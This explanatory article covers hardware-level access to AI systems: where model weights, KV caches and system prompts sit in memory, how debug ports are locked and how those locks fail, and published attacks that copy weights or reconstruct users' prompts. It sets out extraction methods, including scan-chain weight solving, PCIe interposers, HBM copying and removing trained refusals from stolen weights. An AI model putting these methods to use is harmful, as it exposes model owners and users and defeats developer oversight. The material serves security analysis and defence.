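# Hardware-level administrative access to AI systems: how a model's internal state is read or altered, and what the locks assume

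## What an AI system's internal state is and who can reach it

Hardware-level administrative access to an AI system is the ability to configure, service or debug the machine that runs a model, and thereby read or change the model itself. Server operators, hardware makers and repair technicians have this access, but ordinary chatbot users do not. Most of the techniques come from general computer security and are older than modern AI. They work on AI systems because a trained model is stored as a long list of numbers in memory chips. Someone who can read the chips can copy the model, and someone who can write to them can change how it behaves.

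A hospital that wants to use a commercial language model on patient records, but is not allowed to send them to the model's developer, could license the model and run it on servers that a data-centre firm owns and services. A copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would then be stored on that firm's machines. The firm's technicians could log in to those machines, update their firmware and remove their drives. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports a similar arrangement already on sale, in which Amazon Web Services offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI inside customers' own data centres, for organisations that face restrictions on processing sensitive data elsewhere. In that arrangement, the developer owns the model, Amazon manages the service and the customer controls the building.

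*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider that runs the machines. Each has reason to distrust the other two. Encryption is the usual remedy, but it can't protect the weights and the input while the processor is using them. Inference, the running of a trained model to produce an answer, is arithmetic on their actual values, so the processor needs both in readable form. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on numbers while they stay encrypted, would remove that need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

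The user's data has the same gap. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that encryption protects a prompt on disk and on the network, but the prompt is in plaintext in memory while the model processes it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes both weights and data as exposed to system administrators in traditional computing environments. An attacker with administrative access looks for one of these readable copies or for a key that would produce one.

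### The parts of the internal state

The internal state is everything a running model computes with. In a data-centre server, accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), do the heavy arithmetic, and each has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package. The table gives the usual location of each part. It includes decryption keys, which play no role in the model's arithmetic, because anyone who has the encrypted files needs only the keys to recover the weights.

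| Part | On disk | In main memory | In the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model files, ideally encrypted | In passing, while the model loads | HBM, for as long as the model runs |
| Intermediate values | Not normally | Seldom | Registers and on-chip memory, with overflow into HBM |
| Conversation context | Overflow from a busy server | Overflow from a busy server | HBM |
| Instructions | Text in configuration files or a database | Text, while software assembles a request | HBM, as part of the context |
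| Decryption keys | Normally in a separate key-management service | In the program that decrypts the weights | Only where the accelerator does its own decryption |

The weights are the largest fixed item. By the figures in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model with 70 billion of them takes up about 140 GB. An NVIDIA A100 has 80 GB of HBM, so such a model needs at least two of those accelerators. To generate each token (a word or piece of a word), the accelerators read all the weights, which takes about 70 milliseconds at 2 TB per second. Main memory is far too slow for this, so *Accelerating LLM Inference via Dynamic KV Cache Placement in Heterogeneous Memory System* (2025) treats the full model as permanently resident in HBM. An attacker therefore has a target that stays in place for as long as the service is up. All requests share the same weights, as *FlashAccel* (2026)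 notes, so a change to the copy in HBM affects every user it serves.

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe models that run outside data centres on edge devices, small computers such as NVIDIA's Jetson or a Raspberry Pi that process data where it is produced. Developers shrink these models to fit, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of the 32 used in training. The model file is commonly stored in flash memory, a chip or card that keeps its contents without power, so anyone who has the device also has the memory that holds the model.

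Intermediate values are the results of each step in calculating an answer. They pass through registers and small on-chip memories, where new values overwrite them almost at once, so they are the hardest part of the internal state to capture.

The conversation context lasts much longer. For every token it has processed, a language model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it will need again for each later token. (These keys have nothing to do with encryption.) Serving software stores them in the KV cache so that the accelerator doesn't have to recompute them. *TripleKV* (Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, takes up about 96 KiB per token, or 4.6 GiB for a context of 50,000 tokens. The accelerator used in the paper had room for about six such contexts beside the weights. Twenty AI agents working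 at once needed 127 GiB, nearly four times the available space.

The popular serving program vLLM holds the cache only in GPU memory by default, but operators can extend it to main memory and then to solid-state drives to hold the surplus. With those tiers in use, vLLM copies each finished block to the slower tiers and keeps the faster copy too, so the same stretch of conversation can exist in three places. When a request ends, according to Jaiswal and colleagues, vLLM marks its blocks as free but leaves their contents intact until a new request needs the space. Someone who later reads the memory or the drive may therefore find conversations that their users regard as over.

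Users' text can be recovered from the cache, even though the cache looks like meaningless numbers. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators almost always process, transmit and store it in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the service too much. Luo, Shao and colleagues reconstructed users' inputs from the cache, assuming an attacker who has both the cache and the weights but cannot see the short-lived values in the GPU's registers. In their simplest method, the attacker reverses a matrix multiplication. The model multiplies an input vector *x* by a weight matrix to produce a value vector *v*, so multiplying *v* by the inverse of that matrix gives back *x*. This requires a square, invertible matrix, which older models such as LLaMA-7B have and most current ones lack.

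Their more general method is a search. The attacker runs a private copy of the model, tries candidate tokens for the first position, and keeps the one whose cache entry lies closest to the stolen entry:

*t*ᵢ* = the token *t* that minimises *D*(*K*_leaked at position *i*, *K*_local(*t*) given the tokens before *i*)

The attacker then moves to the next position. The search stays short if the attacker tries tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. Someone who has both the stolen cache and the weights can therefore recover something close to a transcript.

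A company places instructions, often called the system prompt, ahead of every conversation to set the model's role and limits. The company stores them as ordinary text in a file or database, and they become part of the context at the start of each request. An attacker can read or edit them in either place, and editing the stored text requires no knowledge of AI.

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, the weights stay encrypted on disk, and a key-management service releases the decryption key only to software that has passed a check. The service may belong to the cloud provider, run on the model owner's own machine, or sit inside the protected area where inference takes place. The first option is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account can defeat it without attacking the hardware. The intruder can find the encrypted files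 and the key that protects them, then edit the access policy to grant themselves decryption.

### The levels of access

A user sends text to the AI system and receives text back. Another customer on the same physical server has little more access. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, calls this customer a tenant and describes tenants as having access only to their own resources, unless a flaw in the isolation between customers exposes someone else's.

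On an ordinary server, the operating-system administrator can open the model files, inspect the memory of any running program and replace the software that serves the model. Cloud machines usually have another layer underneath, the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines without restriction, according to ANSSI, and the administrator inside a virtual machine cannot see this happening. Operators who cannot log in to a virtual machine may still have access to the interfaces for shutting it down, duplicating it or changing its security settings, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the control plane.

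Firmware, the layer below the hypervisor, is software stored in the hardware that starts the machine and switches many of its protections on or off. Some of it runs on separate management processors. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer inside a server that lets administrators manage the server remotely. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) stresses that it operates apart from the operating system and works even when the system is shut down. It can restart the server, attach a virtual disk, open a remote console and install new firmware, while security tools on the host monitor only the layer above it, as Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) points out. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system that can also manage and guard its host. An attacker can use that same position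 against the host. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* covers a demonstration in which access to a DPU was enough to read and modify a model in memory.

A network card can reach a computer's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write memory without going through the main processor. Computers rely on DMA for speed. A piece of hardware called the IOMMU limits which parts of memory each device may reach. The operating system or hypervisor normally sets those limits, so how well the IOMMU protects a model depends on how well it is configured.

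Physical possession is the last level of access that an operator or thief can normally reach. ANSSI assumes that a physical attacker can read and write memory without restriction and can tap or alter the traffic on any bus, the wiring that carries data between components. The attacker can also connect to a debug port, a connection on a chip or board that engineers use to read and set registers and memory, often through the JTAG standard. Manufacturers need these ports to test and repair hardware, and usually lock them before sale. ANSSI also considers the manufacturer, which may be able to obtain the secret keys built into the chip.

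Each level can usually override those above it. An operating system refuses to open a file by running a check, which is a set of instructions in memory. A hypervisor can change those instructions, or skip them and read the file's contents directly. A person who has removed the drive also bypasses the check. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, states the general principle that a breach in one layer can circumvent the security of any layer above it.

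This rule has exceptions, because levels of access don't always follow a strict order. A technician who can open the machine may have only ten minutes and no password, while a remote administrator with every password may never see the machine. Someone holding the chip can do little through a locked debug port. Confidential computing is designed to break the rule by running the model in a hardware-isolated area that even the hypervisor is not meant to read.

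### Controls in the weights and controls around them

Developers restrict what a model will do in two ways. Some restrictions come from training and are stored in the model's weights, so a trained refusal to help with a weapon, for example, is copied whenever the weights are. The others are separate software: filters that screen prompts and answers, monitoring that flags suspicious accounts, usage limits, and licence checks that stop the program when a contract lapses.

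A copy of the weights includes none of that software. The new holder needs suitable accelerators and a serving program to run the model, but has no reason to install the filter or the licence check. The developer cannot cut off access by closing an account, because running the copy does not require one. RAND, the US research organisation, says that someone who steals a model's weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

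A copied model keeps its trained refusals, but whoever holds the copy may be able to remove them. The refusals are a pattern spread through the same numbers that hold the model's other abilities, and no lock separates them from the rest. Further training added them and can also remove them if it uses different examples. Smith and Ingram note more generally that attackers with access to a model can modify its parameters to suit their objectives. The holder of a private copy can also make as many attempts as they like without being observed.

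An attacker who alters the weights on the original server is in a weaker position, at least at first, because the filters and monitoring are still in place between the altered model and its users and may catch some of the results. But if these safeguards run on the same machine as the model, the access that changed the weights may well be enough to disable them too.

### Reading, altering and querying

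Reading a model's internal state and altering it are separate threats, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) lists theft and manipulation of models as distinct risks. Reading breaks confidentiality because the attacker gets a copy. The original works as before, so the owner may never notice. An attacker who alters the state breaks its integrity, and may never see the model as a whole. The two attacks can require different capabilities: someone who monitors a hardware bus learns what passes along it without changing anything, whereas someone who disturbs a memory chip until stored bits flip may change a weight without being able to read it. Encrypting memory hides its contents but does not necessarily let the hardware detect tampering, and the Confidential Computing Consortium accordingly treats confidentiality and integrity as separate properties.

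Extraction by ordinary queries differs from both. In this attack, which Smith and Ingram class with adversarial AI, a person sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to build an imitation or to estimate some of the parameters. The attacker needs only a user's access and usually gets an approximation. The queries pass through the developer's filters, usage limits and logs, which are the natural defences against this attack but do not stop a technician who can read the memory. A locked debug port does not prevent extraction by query, which therefore lies outside the subject of hardware access.

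## How administrative ports are locked and what each lock assumes

Manufacturers usually leave the debug ports they use for testing and repair in the finished product. One such port is JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, the engineers who developed the standard. Lauterbach's *Application Note JTAG Interface* (2024), a manual from a maker of debugging tools, lists two usual functions. Boundary scan tests the connections between a chip and its circuit board, which lets a factory find bad solder joints. Debug access exposes the chip's registers and memory.

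AI chips have these ports too. Google's *Debugging on Coral NPU*, which documents a processor core for AI, explains that when a design moves from simulation to silicon, engineers lose much of their control over it and much of their understanding of its state. The JTAG port restores some of both by letting a debugger halt the core and step through a program.

The need for debug access continues after the sale. *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022), a specification from the processor designer Arm, says the uses of a debug connection include loading software in the factory, extracting logs and recovering devices that no longer start. When a customer returns a failed accelerator, its maker may want the same access to find out whether the fault is in the chip, the memory or the firmware. A machine that doesn't start can't run diagnostic software, so the port may be the only way to examine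 it.

The same access bypasses password protection. *CWE-1191*, an entry in a public catalogue of weaknesses kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes a home router with a login prompt and well-chosen passwords. Someone who connects to its JTAG port can halt the processor before the operating system starts and shows the login prompt, then change data or copy all the firmware. On an edge device, the copy could include the AI model.

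A chip has the weakness known as CWE-1191 if it fails to check, or checks incorrectly, whether the person using its debug port may access its internal registers and test modes. MITRE listed CWE-1191 among the most important hardware weaknesses in 2021 and 2025. Chipmakers use five main kinds of lock to avoid it, often in combination.

| Lock | What the holder needs | What the lock assumes | How the assumption fails |
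|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented port or sequence | Knowledge of where the port is or what opens it | Outsiders will not find out | Inspection, automated search, a leaked manual |
| Shared or default password | The password | Owners change it, and the port limits guesses | A published default, unlimited guesses, one leak |
| Configuration setting | Administrator rights over the setting | Someone switched it on, and no intruder can switch it off | A permissive factory default, a skipped step, a stolen login |
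| Fuse that disables the port | Nothing, since no one is meant to get in | The rest of the chip obeys the fuse | An override, an unguarded second path, an induced fault |
| Signed challenge-response | A private key, or a signature from whoever holds it | The key stays secret and the device checks correctly | A stolen signing key, a coding error, an induced fault |

### Secret ports and Kerckhoffs's principle

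The simplest lock is to keep the port secret. Designers sometimes hide the debug connections in the middle layers of the circuit board. MITRE describes this mainly as a workaround for chips that have no authorisation of their own. Manufacturers can also hide functions behind a publicly known port. The JTAG standard defines only a few instructions, and Lauterbach notes that manufacturers may use the remaining codes as they like, so a chip may respond to instructions that aren't in any public manual. Other designs open the port only after the chip's pins receive a particular pattern of signals.

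All of these depend on outsiders not finding something that is present in every unit sold. *Reverse Engineering of RFID devices* (2015) makes this point about secret triggers and undocumented debug functions in general. Software with a secret way in must contain code that checks for the secret, and hardware with one must contain registers and gates that none of its public functions explain, so an investigator can look for either. *ROSA* (2025) searches for software backdoors by fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many varied inputs, and gives forgotten debug access as an example of an unintentional backdoor. Hidden pins are no safer, since someone with the board can wire directly to them. An outsider may not have to search at all, because repair contractors and former employees also know these details.

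Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, traces this view to an 1883 article on military cryptography by the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs. Under the second of its six rules, a system must not require secrecy, and an enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the idea as "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change. Petitcolas takes the two rules together as advice that any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because each one is a possible point of failure.

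If a debug port's only protection is that outsiders don't know which register setting enables it, an attacker with the maker's full internal manual can open it. This violates Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to stay secure even when everything about its design except the key is known. The maker also can't fix the problem after the manual leaks, because it can't move a register or reroute a circuit board in machines it has already sold. A key would protect the port even if the manual leaked, and the owner could replace a leaked key if the device allowed it. The principle does not oblige a maker to publish its designs, only to make sure that security would survive publication.

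A small public design shows the difference between preventing accidents and preventing attacks. *JTAG Integration Concept for OCP MXFP8 Streaming MAC* proposes a debug port for a circuit in Tiny Tapeout, a project that makes small chip designs from many contributors. The circuit multiplies numbers in FP8, an 8-bit format, and adds up the results, an operation that largely makes up neural networks. The port would open when 16 input pins carried one particular pattern, if the user had switched on a debug mode at the start of the calculation. Fuller versions of the port would expose the running total and the circuit's internal state.

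The designers chose the pattern to keep the debug circuitry from interfering with normal operation or switching on by accident. It suits that purpose because random signals would match it only once in 65,536 tries on average. It would provide no security, because anyone who reads the proposal would know the pattern.

Keeping the pattern secret would not help much. If a secret has *n* bits and the attacker can make *r* guesses per second, trying every value takes

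*T* = 2ⁿ / *r* seconds

and an average search takes half as long. At 1,000 guesses per second, the 65,536 possible 16-bit patterns take about 66 seconds. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the same attacker would need about 10²⁸ years. An attacker who was a million times faster would still need 10²² years. The length of the secret therefore matters far more than the speed of the attacker, provided that the maker chose the key at random and nobody has leaked it.

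Obscurity may still be worth adding to a real lock, because it can delay an attacker. According to *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an online encyclopedia article, British codebreakers attacking the German Enigma machine were held up because they didn't know how its keyboard connected to its rotors. A modern experiment gives a rough idea of how long such a delay can be. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) used a laser to attack the debug controls of the RP2350, a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, but first had to find a register whose position on the chip was unknown. Transistors give off faint light when they switch, so Plin photographed the chip while it repeatedly changed different bits of the register, and compared the images. Plin made five comparisons of about 11 hours each, so finding the register took around 55 hours of imaging, plus preparation time.

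A delay like that could stop a technician who has ten minutes alone with a server, but not someone who has stolen the device and can work on it for months. It also tends to hold up only the first attacker, because chips of the same version share a layout and anyone can publish a map of it. MITRE advises against relying only on withheld documentation to secure private registers. Secrecy also hurts defenders, because outside researchers without the documentation are less likely to find and report mistakes in a lock.

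### Passwords and the limits on guessing

An owner can change a password, which makes it a better secret than a hidden pin. But a new machine needs an initial password so that its first administrator can log in, and makers often use the same one for a whole product line. *Installation for DPU Mode*, NVIDIA's public setup guide for its BlueField DPU, gives the default password for the card's own BMC and explains how to change it. Until an administrator does so, anyone who can reach the card's management connection can look up the password and log in.

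The BlueField's rules for the replacement password are stricter. The password must have between 12 and 20 characters, and the BMC locks the account for 10 minutes after 10 consecutive wrong attempts. This limits an attacker who could otherwise make 1,000 guesses per second to about 1,440 per day. Trying every value of a 16-bit secret would then take about 46 days instead of 66 seconds, and guessing a random 12-character password would be infeasible. The lockout does not protect against a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login.

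Guessing limits and long passwords work only if the designers implement them correctly. MITRE gives two examples from a flawed chip design used in HACK@DAC 2021, a hardware security contest. In one, the JTAG port checked a password properly but did not count wrong attempts, so an attacker could guess indefinitely. In the other, the port was supposed to check a 512-bit secret, but the code used only 32 of the bits and filled the rest with zeros. At 1,000 guesses per second, an attacker could try every 32-bit value in about 50 days. A buyer who read the specification would have seen a 512-bit secret and a sound cryptographic function and had no reason to suspect either fault.

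### Settings, and the paths they leave open

Many ports have a setting that closes them, but it works only if someone uses it. NVIDIA's BlueField, for example, is a DPU that can guard its host server, but its setup guide states that the card trusts the host by default. The guide says that users "must" disable an interface called RShim on the host's side to protect the card from threats from the host. According to NVIDIA's description of the RShim setting, the host can access the registers of the card's embedded processor as long as the interface is enabled. *NIC Mode Installation*, NVIDIA's guide for using a BlueField as a plain network adapter, says that users "may" disable it.

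The default suits a company that owns the whole server and wants to install and update the card from the host. It is a poor fit for a data centre that rents out entire servers, because each customer then administers a host. If the operator leaves the default in place, a customer, or an intruder who has taken over the host, may be able to tamper with the processor meant to guard against them.

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* classifies both of the card's default modes as "Host-trusted". Zero Trust mode, the alternative, can disable RShim, stop the host from installing firmware on the card and block several other functions, each of which the operator can restrict separately. The host can't switch this mode on or off, but an administrator of the card's own operating system or of its BMC can. The lock therefore assumes that someone completed the setup and that no intruder has since obtained either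 login. An operator relying on it needs to check the current setting, because the original installation record would not show a later change.

A setting protects only the paths it covers. MITRE's *CWE-1299* describes a weakness in which a chip guards the main path to something valuable but leaves another path open. For example, a designer might check who is changing a chip's internal registers when the request comes over PCIe, the main connection between a processor and its expansion cards, but forget requests that come over USB or a serial port. Some registers also have a second address, called a mirror, and writing to either address has the same effect. If the check covers only the first, an attacker can use the second.

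Real products have had this weakness. In one case that MITRE lists, a chip blocked reads of its flash memory over the data bus but still allowed access over the instruction bus. GCVE's vulnerability database page *CWE-1299* links 19 reported flaws to this type of weakness. One, published in February 2026, affects Intel's QuickAssist technology on some platforms and may allow an attacker to gain higher privileges.

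MITRE's *TID-115*, an entry in a separate catalogue of threats to embedded devices, links both CWE-1191 and CWE-1299 to the extraction of firmware, keys and passwords through hardware ports. A maker can fix CWE-1191 by correcting the faulty check on the debug port. To rule out CWE-1299, it needs a complete list of the ways to reach each protected item, and it is easy to miss one on a chip with dozens of interfaces. The BlueField's default resembles CWE-1299, except that NVIDIA documents the open path and provides the means to close it.

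### Fuses that close the port for good

A maker can avoid both passwords and changeable settings by disabling the port permanently. Makers usually do this by setting a fuse, a memory element inside the chip that can change only once. Attackers then can't open the port with a leaked secret or by deceiving an administrator. But the maker can't use the port either, so it gives up the repairs and failure analysis that justified having one.

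*Zirah* (2026), which presents a homemade device for producing digital signatures, describes the protection levels of the device's STM32F407 microcontroller. Level 0 leaves the memory open. Level 1 blocks a debugger from reading the flash memory, and returning the chip to level 0 erases that memory. Level 2 permanently disables the debug port. On an edge device with an AI model in its flash memory, a lock like level 1 would let a repairer reopen the port, but doing so would delete the model, which the owner could then reinstall.

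Someone still has to turn the protection on. *Zirah* reports leaving an earlier board at level 0, then copying a signing key out of its flash memory and producing a valid signature without the board. A separate security chip on the same board kept its own key safe but could not protect the copied key, which was stored in the microcontroller.

Locking a port with a fuse also depends on the rest of the chip following the fuse's setting, and Plin's attack on the RP2350 shows how that can fail. The chip stores its permanent instruction to disable debugging in eight copies and follows it if at least three are set, so damage to a few copies would not reopen the port. Plin instead targeted an ordinary register that can override the instruction while the chip is running. Laser pulses at two points less than two thousandths of a millimetre apart changed two bits in that register, which reopened full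 debug access to one of the chip's two processor cores until that core was fully reset.

The register's software locks did not stop the laser; Raspberry Pi documents them only as protection against accidental writes by software. Plin then used a special reset that halts the chip before its firmware can block access to a protected page of memory, and read a 128-bit test secret from that page.

The attack required about $250,000 of equipment and physical possession of the chip. Plin had to open the chip's package destructively and demonstrated the result on a single unit. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) puts the price of equipment for disturbing a chip's supply voltage at tens of dollars, and for electromagnetic pulses at a few hundred. A well-timed disturbance can make a processor skip an instruction, and skipping the one that decides whether to allow debugging is enough to defeat the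 lock. This applies equally to passwords and signatures, since a chip that checks either must also act on the result. Cheap tools don't guarantee success against a well-defended chip, however. The RP2350 in Plin's experiment had its detectors for such disturbances set to maximum sensitivity.

### Signed permission for each session

Challenge-response authorisation keeps the port usable for repairs without storing a password in the device. Arm's *An introduction to PSA Authenticated Debug Access Control* blames a lack of standardisation for the slow adoption of secure debugging in the past. The company's specification, now at version 1.0.1, is an attempt to fix that, and works as follows:

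1. The technician's computer asks the device for debug access, and the device replies with a challenge, ideally a random number that it will never use again.
2. Whoever holds the private key signs a token that responds to the challenge and lists the permissions requested. In one of Arm's examples, a cloud service generates the token while the technician waits.
3. The device checks the signature against a public key that the maker installed earlier. If the signer's key is a different one, a chain of certificates must link it to the installed key.
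4. If everything matches, the device opens the parts that the permissions cover. A full power-on reset should lock it again.

Someone who records the exchange can't replay the token later, because the next challenge will be different.

The permissions are a string of bits, one for each kind of access, with 1 meaning that the device grants it. The device calculates the final string as

*P* = (*R* AND *C* AND *D*) OR (*F* AND NOT *D*)

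*R* is the set of permissions the technician requested, and *C* is the set that every certificate in the chain allows. *D* marks the permissions that a debugging session can control on this device, and *F* supplies fixed values for the others. A technician who requests memory access with a certificate that covers only the logs will get the logs at most. Certificates can also limit access to one product family, one stage in a device's life or one device.

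This design meets Kerckhoffs's test, since Arm publishes the whole protocol and only the private keys need to stay secret. It still assumes, as the specification states, that nobody can alter the installed public keys, that nobody can predict the device's challenges, and that both sides store their credentials securely. An attacker who could replace the public keys with their own would be able to sign their own tokens. The specification does not cover the circuits that enforce the access decision, so a chip could verify every signature correctly and still fall to an attack like Plin's on the register that opens the port. It also does not require the debugging session to be encrypted, so someone tapping the cable might be able to read whatever an authorised technician reads.

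Open-source software already uses the standard. Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC (Authenticated Debug Access Control)* documents support for it in security firmware for small devices. Trusted Firmware's *Authenticated Debug Access Control component* shows developers adding support for a platform in Neoverse, Arm's line of server processors. This is relevant to AI data centres, but it doesn't show how many of their servers use the protocol.

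### One leaked secret, or ten thousand

The damage from a leaked secret depends on how many machines accept it. Suppose an operator has 10,000 edge devices that all store the same debug password. An attacker who extracts it from one device can open any other they can reach. If the extraction needed equipment as expensive as Plin's, the equipment would cost $25 per device across the fleet. If every device had its own password, the attacker would have to obtain and dismantle each one. Later attacks would cost less than the first because the equipment is reusable, but each would still take time and destroy or damage a device.

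Recovery from a leak differs just as much. When a shared password leaks, the operator has to change it on 10,000 devices, some of which may be switched off or in storage. If the password is in permanent memory, the operator can't change it at all. When a secret used by only one device leaks, the operator can retire that device. Shared secrets remain attractive because any technician can service any machine without looking up a password or connecting to a key service.

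With public-key signatures, a device stores only the public key, and an attacker who extracts it can't use it to sign anything. Arm's specification allows a maker to install one public key in all its devices, a different key in each, or a mixture. If all the devices share a key, anyone who steals the matching private key can unlock every one of them. Separate keys limit the damage from a single theft, but if the maker keeps all the private keys in one database, a breach of that database could expose them all.

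Certificates can limit the damage from a leaked key. The maker can keep its most powerful key on a computer with no network connection and use it only to sign certificates for less powerful keys. A service centre might then hold a key that works for one product family, and a developer one that works for a single device. If either key leaks, it opens only the devices its certificate covers. The most powerful key can still open every device, but the maker holds it, and it is no longer stored in thousands of machines on other people's premises. Operators of these devices must trust the maker to guard that key and to refuse signatures to the wrong people.

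## Copying a model through ports, buses and physical emissions

An attacker who gets past a port's lock still has to move the model out of the machine. A model with *P* weights of *b* bytes each crosses a link that carries *r* bits per second in

*T* = 8*Pb* / *r* seconds

The table compares the 140 GB model mentioned earlier (70 billion weights of two bytes each) with a 1 MB model for a small device, such as one that listens for a spoken command.

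| Route | Speed | 140 GB model | 1 MB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal bus (PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes) | 63 GB/s | About 2 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| Management network | 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 8 milliseconds |
| Debug port | 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 0.8 seconds |

These are minimum times, calculated as if the link carried only weights. Real copying can be much slower. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that an attacker needed about 45 seconds to copy 48 GB out of a GPU over a link with a nominal speed of 32 GB/s. At that rate, roughly 1 GB/s, copying the 140 GB model would take a little over two minutes.

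A technician with ten minutes at a 10 Mbit/s debug port could copy 750 MB, about 0.5% of the large model. Someone who already has the encrypted model file needs only the 256-bit decryption key, which the same port could transmit in 26 microseconds.

Researchers have shown that an attacker who cannot read a model's weights through any port or bus can calculate them from other information the hardware exposes, such as each layer's outputs or the electromagnetic field around the chip.

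### Solving for the weights through test circuits

Most chips contain test circuits called scan chains. In test mode, a scan chain connects the chip's registers end to end, so each tick of the clock moves every bit one place along and pushes one bit out of the chip. A tester can run the chip for a chosen number of ticks, freeze it and read what the registers held at that moment. Researchers have used scan chains to steal keys from encryption chips since 2004.

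The first scan-chain attack on a neural network dates from 2021. In *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, Potluri and Aysu assumed that the attacker works at a company that tests chips for other firms, and so has legitimate access to the test mode. In *SoK*, a survey of hardware attacks on neural networks, Potluri and Koushanfar add that engineers also have this access when they test devices already in the field.

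Potluri and Aysu did not assume that the attacker could read the weights, or even the partial results of each calculation. Their attacker saw only the finished output of each neuron, the basic unit of a network. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. They used the common function ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the attacker sets every input to zero except one, with value *c*, the output is

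*f*(*c*) = max(0, *wc* + *b*)

Above zero this is a straight line, and two points on a line are enough to find its slope. The attacker measures the output, raises the input by a small amount *δ* and measures again:

*w* = [*f*(*c* + *δ*) − *f*(*c*)] / *δ*  and  *b* = *f*(*c*) − *wc*

In one example, a neuron's output stayed at zero until the input passed 0.61. Potluri and Aysu set the input to 1.4, above that point, and recovered a weight of 0.0385 and a bias of −0.0236. Repeating this for each input of each neuron gives the whole first layer.

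Deeper layers are harder because a change to one input affects many first-layer neurons, and all of them feed each neuron in the next layer. One measurement then gives a single equation with many unknown weights. The attacker needs an input that switches on just one first-layer neuron, so that only one unknown remains. Dividing the change in the second-layer output by *δ* and by the known first-layer weight gives the second-layer weight. Finding such an input means solving a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can usually do. A random search through more than 10 billion candidates had not found one after a week.

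Potluri and Aysu tested the attack on six networks in a software simulation of an AI chip. The largest had 100,480 weights and biases and processed images of handwritten digits. The attack recovered all of them with about 43,000 queries, and no value was wrong by more than 2 parts in 10¹⁵. The best earlier attack that used only the network's final outputs needed about 3 million queries, and its largest error was almost 800,000 times greater. Potluri and Aysu's attack needed fewer queries and was more accurate because access to the intermediate outputs let the attacker solve one layer at a time.

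The method did not scale well, as the inequalities became harder to solve in deeper networks. In 2023, Jiang, Potluri and Ho, in *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced them with ordinary regression. Their networks used the sigmoid activation function, which turns each sum into a different number between 0 and 1. An attacker who sees the output *y* can therefore reverse the function, written *h*, and recover the sum. For layer *i*, with weight matrix *W* and bias vector *b*,

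*h*⁻¹(*y*ᵢ) = *W*ᵢ *y*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ

The attacker knows everything here except the weights *W*ᵢ and biases *b*ᵢ. Each random query adds one equation for every neuron in every layer, so the attacker can use the same queries for the whole network. A neuron with 784 inputs has 785 unknowns (784 weights and one bias), so an exact solution needs at least 785 queries.

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 digit-recognition networks, the largest with about 1.6 million weights and biases. Their attack needed between 785 and 2,049 queries, while the 2021 method needed between about 51,500 and 3.3 million. Twelve of the 14 copies matched the originals' accuracy exactly, and the other two were within one percentage point. On five of the networks, the 2021 method failed on an entire layer and produced copies that did no better than guessing.

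Some of the copies were not exact. Many neurons in the deeper layers gave outputs very close to 0 or 1, so different queries produced nearly the same equations, and several sets of weights fitted them. Jiang and colleagues chose the set with the smallest weights. Such a copy behaves like the original on ordinary inputs, which is enough for someone who wants to use the model commercially.

Both studies simulated the hardware and attacked models far smaller than a language model. Even so, they show that hiding the weights doesn't protect them if an attacker can read each layer's inputs and outputs. A properly locked test port would stop both attacks. Potluri and Aysu also suggest adapting defences from encryption chips, such as clearing the registers whenever a chip switches into test mode.

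### Reading the bus and the accelerator's memory

In a data-centre server, a model's weights normally cross the bus only once, when the service loads them into the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An attacker can record them during that transfer or read them from HBM afterwards.

Hermes, an earlier attack that Jain and colleagues describe, records a model's weights as they travel from the host to the GPU. The attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit placed between a component and its socket, into the PCIe connection between the two. The interposer captures each packet and its destination memory address. Hermes works out the model's layers from the packets' order, size and addresses, and takes the weights from their contents. It reconstructed models without loss of precision and left nothing in the system's logs. If a model loads only once, an attacker who installs the interposer afterwards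 must wait for a restart or cause one. Hermes also has to read the traffic on the link, which confidential computing encrypts.

TunnelS, another attack that Jain and colleagues describe, reads the weights after they have reached HBM. The attacker modifies the GPU driver on a machine that takes no part in running the model, then copies the HBM contents across PCIe while the link is idle, which is most of the time. They measured a peak of 6 GB/s on their 32 GB/s link, during loading. The copying therefore doesn't interrupt the service, and users may not notice it.

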